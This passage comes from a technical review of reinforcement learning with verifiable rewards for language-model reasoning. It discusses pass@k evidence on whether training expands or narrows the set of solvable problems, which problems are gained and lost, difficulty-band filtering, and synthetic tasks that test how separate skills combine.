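A newly solved problem is one that only the trained model solved within the budget, and a lost problem is one that only the base model solved. On one stretch of LiveCodeBench, Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, with four problems lost and one newly solved. In Yang's test, the ProRL model solved 22 fewer problems than its base model overall, but it newly solved 11.

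A lead for the base model at large k therefore shows that the trained model failed some problems the base model solved. It does not show that the trained model solved no new ones, which the ceiling claim also requires. A trained model that leads by ten problems must have solved at least ten that its base model missed, but it could have solved forty such problems and failed thirty that the base model solved.

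Some of these gains and losses are also due to chance. A problem with a pass rate of 0.005 has a roughly even chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts. If the same model were sampled in two such rounds, with no training in between, about half of these problems would be solved in one round but not the other.

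## Which problems are gained and lost during training

A pass@k curve shows only the net effect of the problems a model gains and loses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by following individual test problems through one long training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the whole set), with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch.

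Single-attempt accuracy on the benchmarks barely improved after epoch 5. The share of correct rollouts on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%. On the average of Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining, meaning further updates on a problem that can add almost nothing to the measure of interest. Such updates became common late in the run, when the share of training problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct had grown from 16% to 64%.

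Stopping at epoch 5 would have prevented only about half of the loss. The base model's pass@256 on the two benchmarks averages 79.7% in the paper's main results, so training had already lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points by epoch 5, while pass@1 was still rising.

### How many of the gains are luck

Yuan and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, using the base model and six checkpoints. The base model solved 711 problems at least once and failed the other 265. At epoch 2, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them, and it failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. They conclude that RLVR teaches the model to solve new problems, but that larger losses hide these gains in the aggregate curve.

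Chance alone would move some problems from unsolved to solved. A model with a 0.001 pass rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256.

An appendix to the paper addresses this with an exact test. Each problem has 512 attempts, 256 from the base model and 256 from the trained one. If the problem's pass rate has not changed, its successes should be spread at random among those attempts. The probability that all c successes come from the trained model is then C(256, c)/C(512, c), which is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3.1% for five. The same calculation applies to losses, where all the successes come from the base model.

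| Successes in the 256 attempts that solved the problem | Gains, epoch 2 | Gains, epoch 20 | Losses, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

The losses are clearly real. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally common on average, because swapping the two sets of attempts turns every gain into a loss. At epoch 20, losses outnumbered gains four to one, and about ten to one among problems with five or more successes.

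The evidence for gains is much weaker. Of the 152 lost problems, 61 had exactly one success under the base model. If such problems have a pass rate of about 1 in 256, a pool large enough to produce 61 single successes would also produce about 38 problems with no successes in one set of attempts and at least one in the next. Luck could therefore account for all 38 gains at epoch 20.

Only the gains with many successes are hard to explain by luck. For any fixed pass rate, the chance of no success in 256 attempts followed by at least five in the next 256 is below 1%. Among 976 problems, one or two such cases would not be surprising, and there were three. One of the three had at least ten successes, which would rarely happen by luck even among this many problems.

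Yuan and colleagues also point to 68 problems that the base model failed and the trained model solved at two or more checkpoints in a row. This repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because every checkpoint is compared with the same base attempts. If a problem's pass rate stays at 0.005 throughout training, the base model has a 28% chance of missing it, and any two later checkpoints then have a 52% chance of both solving it. A second set of base attempts at the 265 problems would have been a better check.

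Answer placement may explain other gains. The base model has 193 unsolved OlympiadBench problems in the tracking data, but the paper's main results, where a correct answer in any box of the response counts, imply only about 145. The base model may therefore have found the answer to some of the "unsolved" problems but not put it where the tracking data's stricter check required.

### Training only on failures

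Yuan and colleagues also tested which updates cause the losses. They did four runs, each of which updated the model only on problems with one set number of correct rollouts (zero, one, four or eight) out of the current eight. The run that used problems with no correct rollouts finished above the base model's pass@256 on both benchmarks they tested. Runs on problems with more correct rollouts tended to finish lower.

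GRPO gets no signal from groups with zero or eight successes, so it has no counterpart to the runs on those problems. The restricted runs instead gave every wrong rollout a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so the zero-success run trained the model only by making sampled errors less likely.

When training makes a wrong answer less likely, the freed probability doesn't always go to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to wrong answer A, 0.3 to wrong answer B and 0.1 to the correct answer C, with a separate adjustable score for each. Penalising a sampled B raises the scores of A and C in proportion to their current probabilities, so A gains most. With a step size of 1, C falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Penalising a sampled A instead raises C to 0.12, and since A is sampled twice as often as B, C gains on average. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La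 and colleagues (2025) warn of the first case, in which penalising one wrong answer strengthens a more common wrong answer.

The zero-success run also does not show that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts still has no success in most groups of eight. Many of the training problems in this run were probably of this kind, and pass@256 may have risen because rare solutions to similar test problems became slightly more common.

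Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). Before training on a problem, it treats all pass rates as equally likely. It then revises that assumption using the eight rollouts and weights the update by how much a higher pass rate would be expected to improve pass@k. They set k to 16, which gives problems with zero, one, two and three successes weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Problems with four or more successes get no update.

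They applied this weighting on top of W-RF, an existing method that gives correct rollouts 0.3 times the weight of wrong ones. The table compares BBG with W-RF and with two simpler remedies.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 53.3 |
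| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 53.3 |
| W-RF, no updates at 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 | 53.3 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

BBG mostly kept the model from losing problems the base model could solve. At 256 attempts it matched the base model on OlympiadBench and Minerva, and its ten-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to three of 30 problems. Stopping W-RF early, without any gating, closed more than three-quarters of its gap to BBG on OlympiadBench. BBG had lower first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) than ordinary GRPO, with 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench and 75.6% against 77.5% on MATH-500. All these figures come from one run per method.

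### Equal pass rates, opposite outcomes

A model's average pass rate can rise during training even if the model stops solving some problems. In Yang's pair of AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. The average pass rate on the pair rose from 0.11 to 0.41, but the number of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from two to one.

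Such divergence is common. Yang fitted a curve that predicts each problem's pass rate after training from its pass rate before, then split the trained model's attempts into two halves and measured each problem's deviation from the curve in each half. If the deviations were only sampling noise, they would be uncorrelated between the halves, but for ProRL the correlation was 0.89. Yang found more variation than a single curve could explain in all 20 comparisons, which included programming tasks and base models outside the Qwen family.

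With this variation taken into account, the typical hard problem became easier. Losses at large k came from a small minority of problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. ProRL and DeepScaleR each lost 33 of the 1,060 competition problems in this way, while ProRL newly solved 11 and DeepScaleR 12. In the comparisons where the trained model fell behind, it lost 1.8% to 3.1% of the problems.

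Yang reports that removing these problems eliminates every crossover. At the largest k, this must be true, because removing every loss leaves only gains. Some problems also fell into this minority by chance. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, ProRL lost 12 and DeepScaleR lost 16. Even if the pass rate had stayed at 1 in 128, about 10 of the 27 would have gone unsolved in another 128 attempts.

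More attempts at the lost problems provide better evidence. In an earlier test with a lower token limit, ProRL lost 22 problems that the base model had solved within 256 attempts. Yang sampled ProRL 4,352 times on each, and it still never solved 13 of them. If ProRL's pass rate on a problem were 1 in 256, the chance of 4,352 failures in a row would be about 1 in 25 million.

The trained models also repeated the same wrong answer to a lost problem unusually often. For the competition problems, a single wrong answer typically accounted for 51% to 58% of responses to a lost problem, compared with 32% for problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. In half of the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. The token limit and answer format did not cause these failures, since more than 99% of responses ended normally with a boxed answer.

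The correct answer to one OlympiadBench problem, for example, is 179/250, and reaching it requires adjusting for overlapping regions. ProRL sometimes identified the overlap in its reasoning but then dropped the adjustment. It gave the wrong answer, 89/125, in 125 of 128 attempts.

Yang's controlled comparison of GRPO with supervised training links this uniformity to the training method. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts. After 100 GRPO updates it gave about 4, and the share of the most common answer rose from 51% to around 84%. After supervised training on worked solutions, it gave 8.6 different answers, and the most common answer's share was 69%.

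All four GRPO models in this comparison fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind, while the supervised model stayed ahead. Yang's whole-curve test confirmed the crossover only for the GRPO run with 8 rollouts per problem. Using 4 or 16 rollouts, or making the penalty for drifting from the base model ten times weaker, made little difference.

### How updates on other problems can erase a solution

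GRPO does not directly reward wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong, so something else must explain the losses. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes them to updates on other problems. At a pass rate of 0.01, most groups of eight contain no correct answer and so do nothing to preserve the rare solution. Updates on easier problems change the shared parameters and can erase that solution before GRPO has reinforced it.

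Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's pass rate to see which ones were lost during training. Zhou used a separate set of base model attempts to assign the groups, so that a lucky first draw would not be mistaken for a later loss. Most of the losses were among what Zhou calls boundary problems, which have pass rates from about 0.2% to 10%. Over three training seeds, GRPO lost an average of 654 of these problems, and pass@256 on the group fell by 39 points. Training produced almost no new solutions to problems with even lower pass rates.

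For problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts, Zhou then replaced the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's responses. With this method, called Per-Problem Base Anchoring, the number of lost boundary problems fell from 654 to 91. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO.

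These scores need independent confirmation. Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO seed exactly match those in Yue and colleagues' earlier table, on both Omni-MATH and MATH-500. Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates, but the GRPO scores in the earlier table come from step 150, and two separate runs would be unlikely to produce identical scores.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of updates on other problems more directly. They trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and, during training, tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written. Updates increasingly lowered these probabilities, an effect they call negative interference. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in these probabilities coincided with larger drops in pass@128.

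This is a correlation, and a lower probability for one correct solution does not mean a lower pass rate. A model that switches to a different method may assign little probability to its old solutions while solving the problem more often. On Minerva, however, such a switch appears to have hurt Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes reasons in ordinary language and sometimes by writing code. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and training moved the model toward it everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at first. The model lost Minerva problems that it had solved with code.

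In Zhou's account, a problem is vulnerable when GRPO rarely samples a correct solution. Nguyen and colleagues add that on-policy training strengthens whatever the base model already favours, including a wrong answer. Their account fits Yang's repeated wrong answers better. It can also explain how a problem with a base pass rate of 0.11 ended at zero, even though GRPO with eight rollouts would initially have found a correct solution in about 60% of groups.

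Yang's comparison of group sizes covered too narrow a range to test Zhou's explanation well. The comparison seems to count against the explanation, since larger groups miss fewer rare solutions and should lose fewer problems. But at a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 4 contains no correct solution 96% of the time, and a group of 16 still contains none 85% of the time.

### Whether the model can still finish the lost solutions

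A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because the model can no longer carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these possibilities with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Zhou and Li group solutions by their first number and operation, so both belong to the "4 ×" group.

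Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, another RLVR algorithm, and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles. They measured changes from step 50 because the base model rarely wrote answers in the required format. By step 275, pass@1 had risen from 0.05 to 0.29, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found had fallen from 34% to 11%. In a public series of GRPO checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.43, while the share of solutions found fell from 47% to 27%.

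Nearly half of the PPO model's drop came from 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275. It found 56% of the valid solutions to these puzzles at step 50 and 29% at step 275. The rest of the drop came from 33 puzzles that it solved at step 50 but not at step 275. Even with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, it solved none of the 33. It also solved no puzzles at step 275 that it had failed at step 50.

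Zhou and Li then measured the probability of complete valid solutions at an early and a late checkpoint. Under PPO, each token before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO models showed a similar contrast. Training had therefore mainly suppressed the first step of these solutions.

Supplying the first step brought back some of the solutions. The late PPO model completed a solution from a designated group in 1.8% of attempts when it chose its own start, and in 21.2% when it was given only the beginning, such as "Let me try: 4 *". With the same help, the model at training step 50 reached 11.3%, so the ability to finish these solutions had improved while the tendency to start them declined. For GRPO, supplying the first step raised the late model's rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

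Late in training, the model was better at completing solutions it no longer used if they had once been common. Zhou and Li found 28 solution groups that the model had used regularly at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the first step, the late model completed 53% of attempts in these groups, compared with 9% in a broader set of 276 groups that it never used.

The 33 lost puzzles are harder to interpret because the model no longer gave a readable answer to any of them. When Zhou and Li inserted a useful first step into the model's failed attempts, it reached a valid solution 23% of the time. But it also did so 12% of the time when they prompted it to continue without supplying any arithmetic. Part of the loss therefore occurred because the model stopped trying or didn't write down an answer, not because a particular first step was suppressed.

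Yang ran a similar test on nine competition problems that ProRL had lost, and got a very different result. Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution by the base model and had ProRL continue from there. None of 288 attempts succeeded with the first 128 tokens of that solution, and only 2 did with the first 512. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, only 17% of attempts reached the right answer.

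The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. After the first operation in Countdown, only about 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain. A competition problem can take thousands of tokens, which gives the model many opportunities to return to its usual wrong answer, as in the problem with the overlapping regions. Zhou and Li also find that finishing a solution becomes a second obstacle when the reasoning is longer. When a model trained with RLVR was started from first steps that it no longer chose by itself, it completed 85% of attempts on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500, but Yang's nine problems were ones that ProRL never solved.

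The two studies agree on supervised training. Zhou and Li trained a model on several worked solutions per puzzle, and it found 71% of all valid solutions with a pass@1 of 0.33. The late GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 0.43, but found only 27% of the solutions. A model trained on only one worked solution per puzzle still found 47%. These results resemble the greater variety of answers in Yang's supervised run and suggest that the narrowing comes from training on the model's own attempts rather than from higher accuracy itself.

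### Consequences for the difficulty band

A difficulty band determines which problems can change the model. If continued training on mostly solved problems causes losses on other problems, the band's upper limit would help prevent those losses as well as save compute. None of these five studies measured pass@256 after training with an ordinary 20–80% band, but several tested either the upper or the lower limit.

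Removing easy problems generally improved pass@k at large k. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, skipping problems with six or more successes out of eight raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench by 3.5 points over full W-RF training but lowered pass@1 by 0.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely response was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method reached a pass@256 of 71.7% on Minerva, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 66.9% for the base model, and its pass@1 was slightly higher than GRPO's. The experiment does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty. With the 1.5B model, the same method still scored below the base model on Minerva.

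The upper limit protects against this kind of overtraining only if the filter keeps measuring pass rates during training. A problem might start with a pass rate of 0.5 and reach 0.9 during training. An offline filter would keep it for the whole run. At a pass rate of 0.9, 57% of its groups of eight rollouts would still contain both successes and failures, and so produce a GRPO update. An online 20–80% band accepts only groups with two to six successes, which would reduce this to 19%.

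The lower limit is harder to judge. A problem with a pass rate of 0.02, which is one of Zhou's boundary problems, produces a mixed group 15% of the time. These groups nearly always contain a single success, and a 20% cutoff discards almost all of them. The cutoff therefore removes updates that could reinforce the rare solution, while updates on other problems can still erase it. BBG instead gives its largest weights to problems with zero or one success.

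Yet one of Zhou's control runs suggests that excluding hard problems can be better than training on them with GRPO. The run excluded every problem that the base model had failed to solve in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose from 68.4% to 70.5% and pass@1 from 25.0% to 26.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that updates on solved problems cause most of the narrowing, because only those updates remained. Stopping GRPO after 300 of the 1,000 updates raised pass@256 to a similar 70.2%, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less overall. Keeping the hard problems and anchoring the model to its base responses on them gave a higher pass@256 than either, at 73.2%.

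## Synthetic tasks that test whether old skills combine into new ones

When a model solves a competition problem, nobody can be sure whether it combined separate skills or repeated a pattern from its pretraining data. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by building tasks from invented operations. They teach the model each operation separately and keep certain combinations out of the training data. They can then test those combinations before and after reinforcement learning, knowing what the model has practised.

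### Nested string functions

Several later experiments build on one that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a separate paper from the overtraining study. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each character. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and applying func_15 to that gives "«a»«b»".

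Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved problems that each used a single function, with the function's code visible. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to memorise what each function did. In the second stage the code stayed hidden. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained the model further on one, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model had therefore been trained on every function in the test, but not on combining those functions.

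Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on three or more functions. Training on pairs led to 64% accuracy on new pairs and 27% on chains of three. On chains of four, the runs that included pairs reached about 15%, up from 1%, although no training problem had more than two functions.

Errors on single functions do not explain why the first model failed. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 81% of pairs. To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify responses to three-function problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread its structure. After training on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most remaining errors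 came from applying a single function incorrectly.

After training on pairs, the model's pass@k lead over the starting model also grew with k on chains of five functions, the opposite of a crossover. The lead was 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024, so training expanded what the model could solve within about a thousand attempts. On one or two functions, the lead shrank as k grew because the starting model could already solve most of those problems with enough attempts.

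Reinforcement learning could therefore start from the model's successes on pairs, and the gains carried over to longer chains that the starting model rarely or never solved. The training run discarded problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, as DAPO does. Training only on problems the model sometimes solves does not limit the trained model to solving those problems.

The first training stage may make the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it was. Training on 116,000 single-function examples could have led Llama to treat every problem as a single function, which would have weakened its existing ability to follow nested code. Reinforcement learning would then have partly restored an old skill. Testing the original Llama on nested problems with the code visible would help show whether it had this skill before the first stage.

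### The supervised control and transfer to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues also trained the model on the same pair problems with rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions, discards the wrong ones, trains the model to imitate the rest, and repeats with the updated model. The model trained this way reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

Both methods learned from the model's own correct solutions, so access to correct examples cannot explain the difference. GRPO also makes sampled errors less likely and draws new solutions after every update, but the comparison does not show which of these mattered. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar difference in a small model trained on symbol-rewriting rules. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early, but the gains then levelled off. With reinforcement learning, the model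 solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

Yuan and colleagues used the number puzzle Countdown to test transfer. They trained some models on both single string functions and two-number Countdown puzzles, then used reinforcement learning only on string problems. The table shows average accuracy on three-number puzzles.

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on three-number puzzles |
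|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

The third row is a control, showing that additional reinforcement learning on strings has little effect on Countdown unless the training includes pairs. The first row shows that practice at combining string functions does not help a model that has not learned the basic Countdown skill. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved only about 6%, though the others solved almost none.

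### Starting with chains that are too long

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11, so 7 + 10 equals 6. Each problem also replaced the numbers with symbols, assigned in a new arrangement. The model had to either apply a list of operations to a known number (evaluation) or work out the number that the operations had started from (inversion).

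Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to both kinds of problem. One version of the training data also contained two-part chains, in which the second problem used the answer to the first. They then trained both resulting models with GRPO on chains of three to five parts. The model already trained on two-part chains improved substantially, but the other did not improve, although it could solve the parts separately. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they note that this conflicts with the string-function result.

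Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three parts, even for the model that had never seen two. The second experiment therefore shows that GRPO failed to learn long chains directly, but not whether it could have learned two-part chains first and then longer ones.

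A complete lack of reward probably does not explain the failure. With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and at least one of eight random guesses is right 53% of the time. GRPO could have received many rewards without ever sampling a correct chain of reasoning.

Another experiment in *Select and Improve* shows how misleading such rewards can be. The researchers taught separate models to reason either forward or backward through the operations, then tested each on inversion problems with six to nine steps.

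| Method taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |

The forward model's score was close to chance, and training barely changed it. The backward model had a working method, and training on the longer problems made that method reliable. Training on problems of two to five steps did not help, probably because the backward model already solved nearly all inversion problems of that length, which left GRPO with little training signal. A filter that removes only all-correct and all-wrong groups would keep many of the long problems for both models, even though only the backward model could learn from them.

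Other studies also found that practice on separate skills was not enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills. Their accuracy on those skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases they failed problems that required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that included no combined problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supplied combined examples by adding worked solutions to nested problems, using most of the original string functions. Reinforcement learning then substantially improved accuracy at several nesting depths.

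### Having the parts and sampling the whole

Qu offers a possible reconciliation by measuring, before training, whether a model can carry out each required operation in isolation and whether it ever produces a complete correct solution within the available number of attempts. A model can do the first without doing the second.

The effect of training should depend on which component skills the model has and how often it combines them. If the model has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never combines them, it may first need worked examples or easier combinations. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs to learn that skill separately.

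Qu's experiment with the digit operations F and G tests these predictions. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checked every intermediate result so that a lucky final answer would not count as correct. After teaching the three models both operations, Qu gave some versions of them 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems. Qu then trained each version for 150 GRPO updates and repeated this training with three random seeds.

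| Mixed examples | Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0 | Gemma-3-1B | 0.000 | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 100 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.064 | 0.452 | 0.180 | 0.482 |
| 100 | Gemma-3-1B | 0.548 | 0.979 | 0.633 | 0.991 |
| 100 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.046 | 0.311 | 0.073 | 0.322 |
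| 300 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.751 | 0.988 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| 300 | Gemma-3-1B | 0.960 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| 300 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.192 | 0.868 | 0.533 | 0.971 |

Without mixed examples, only Gemma improved. It was the one model with a few early successes (6 of the 2,000 training problems). With 100 mixed examples, every model could solve some test problems, and GRPO then helped all three. For Qwen3, the number of test problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 27 to an average of about 72 out of 150. That increase is too large to be sampling luck, and it counts as expansion at a budget of 64 attempts.

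With 300 mixed examples, Qwen3 could already solve 89% of the problems within 64 attempts. GRPO then raised its pass@1 by 24 points and its pass@64 by 11. On the same task, GRPO can therefore look more like expansion or more like sharpening, depending on how often the starting model already succeeds.

Gemma improved unevenly without mixed examples. Its average pass@1 of 0.476 was almost as high as its pass@64 of 0.500, so either it nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed the rest, or the three runs ended very differently. Qu looked for the six early successes only after seeing that Gemma had improved. These successes may plausibly explain the improvement, but a stronger test would use such counts to predict which models will learn.

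Knowing both operations seems to have made the mixed examples more useful. Models that had learned only F gained nothing from 100 mixed examples followed by GRPO, while those that had learned both operations improved after the same number of examples. However, the F-only models still solved no test problems before GRPO, which is enough to predict that they would not improve. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether also measuring the parts gives better predictions than measuring complete solutions alone.

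This distinction can explain much of the disagreement over string functions and modular arithmetic. Both models knew the individual operations. The string model also produced some correct solutions to the pairs it trained on, while the arithmetic model that had seen no two-part examples probably produced too few correct chains to learn from. To confirm this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues would need to count the correct chains the model produced before training, excluding answers that were right by luck.

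### Switching between different skills

The model may also need to learn how to move from one operation to another. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* using data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. In a series of operations on an array, for example, each operation depends on the result of the previous one. Inserting 4 at position 2 changes [1, 2, 3] to [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions count from zero). Deleting position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

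They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single operations or on sequences, with the same number of updates. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. The researchers compared three kinds of task:

- Repeated insertions, which use one skill many times. Training on single insertions gave small gains on sequences, while training on sequences gave larger ones.
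- Mixed insertions and deletions, which require switching between skills. Training on single operations gave little or no gain on sequences, and this model stayed close to the starting model as the number of switches increased.
- Building a segment tree, which involves solving several branches and later combining their results. Training on single operations left accuracy on complete trees near zero beyond short lengths. Training on complete trees helped much more, although accuracy still fell sharply as they grew.

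Training on sequences also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. The results for mixed insertions and deletions were similar for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The comparison favours training on sequences because a problem with ten operations gives the model more practice than a problem with one, and because the sequence tests resemble the sequence training. For the segment trees, the starting model was also near perfect on single operations. Almost every GRPO group would have been all correct, so the model could have learned little from the single-operation run.

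He and colleagues also derive a limit on how often a sequence can fail:

failure rate ≤ coverage factor × error rate on single operations

The coverage factor measures how well the single-operation problems represent the situations that arise in a sequence. If they match perfectly, the factor equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate guarantees at most a 30% failure rate on a 30-step sequence. If some situation is ten times as common in sequences as in the single-operation problems, the factor can be ten times as large, which puts the limit above 100% and guarantees nothing. When several branches are ready at once, the model faces choices that single-operation problems never include, so even perfect accuracy on those problems gives no guarantee for sequences.

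In the same study, supervised training on worked solutions performed well on sequences of the lengths used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning stayed more accurate. The low score that Yuan and colleagues reported for rejection fine-tuning on new pairs is therefore not typical of all supervised training. In both studies, reinforcement learning generalized further beyond the training lengths than supervised training did.

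### How better steps can make a whole problem solvable

Combining skills is easier to explain when the model already knows how to put the steps together and merely makes too many mistakes along the way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives a simple account of this case. If a solution has M steps, every step must be correct, and errors are independent, the pass rate is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

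where p₁ is the probability of getting the first step right, and so on. Suppose each step has a success probability of 0.70 before training and 0.95 afterward. For ten steps, the pass rate rises from 0.70^10, or 0.03, to 0.95^10, or 0.60.

| Steps | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
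| 10 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

For ten-step problems, most of the gain is sharpening by the pass@64 measure, since the model already had an 84% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts. For problems with 20 or 30 steps, sharpening each step by the same amount expands the set of problems the model can solve.

The calculation also shows why a model trained only on problems within a difficulty band can still learn to solve harder ones. A single step with a pass rate of 0.70 falls inside the 20–80% band, but a problem made of ten such steps falls far below it. Training only on the single steps could raise the full problem's pass rate to 0.60.

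To test this account, the researchers built four artificial calculation systems. One adds three-letter sequences position by position, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and wrapping around after Z, so "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 100 GRPO updates on problems with one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

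Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems in at least 16 of 128 attempts, with an average pass rate of about 0.60 on that 22.6%. A problem with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a true pass rate of about 2.3%, but at that rate, 16 successes in 128 attempts would almost never happen by chance. Training therefore expanded the set of problems the models could solve within 128 attempts.

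The gains may not all come from better reasoning. The average training reward began near zero and rose sharply, which could partly reflect the models learning how to present answers. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had performed well, while Qwen lost much less. Because the pass rates of the steps multiply, a decline in one necessary step lowers the pass rate of every longer problem that uses it.

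The paper illustrates the account with a five-step problem, where raising each step's success probability from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the pass rate from 0.0024 to 0.168. It treats a problem with the lower pass rate as practically unsolvable in 128 attempts, but a model would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once. Longer chains make a clearer case for expansion.

### When the probabilities do not multiply

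The formula assumes that success on one step does not affect success on another. Without this assumption, each probability should be the chance of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right. It should also include the chance of choosing the next operation correctly and passing it the correct input, which testing each operation separately does not measure.

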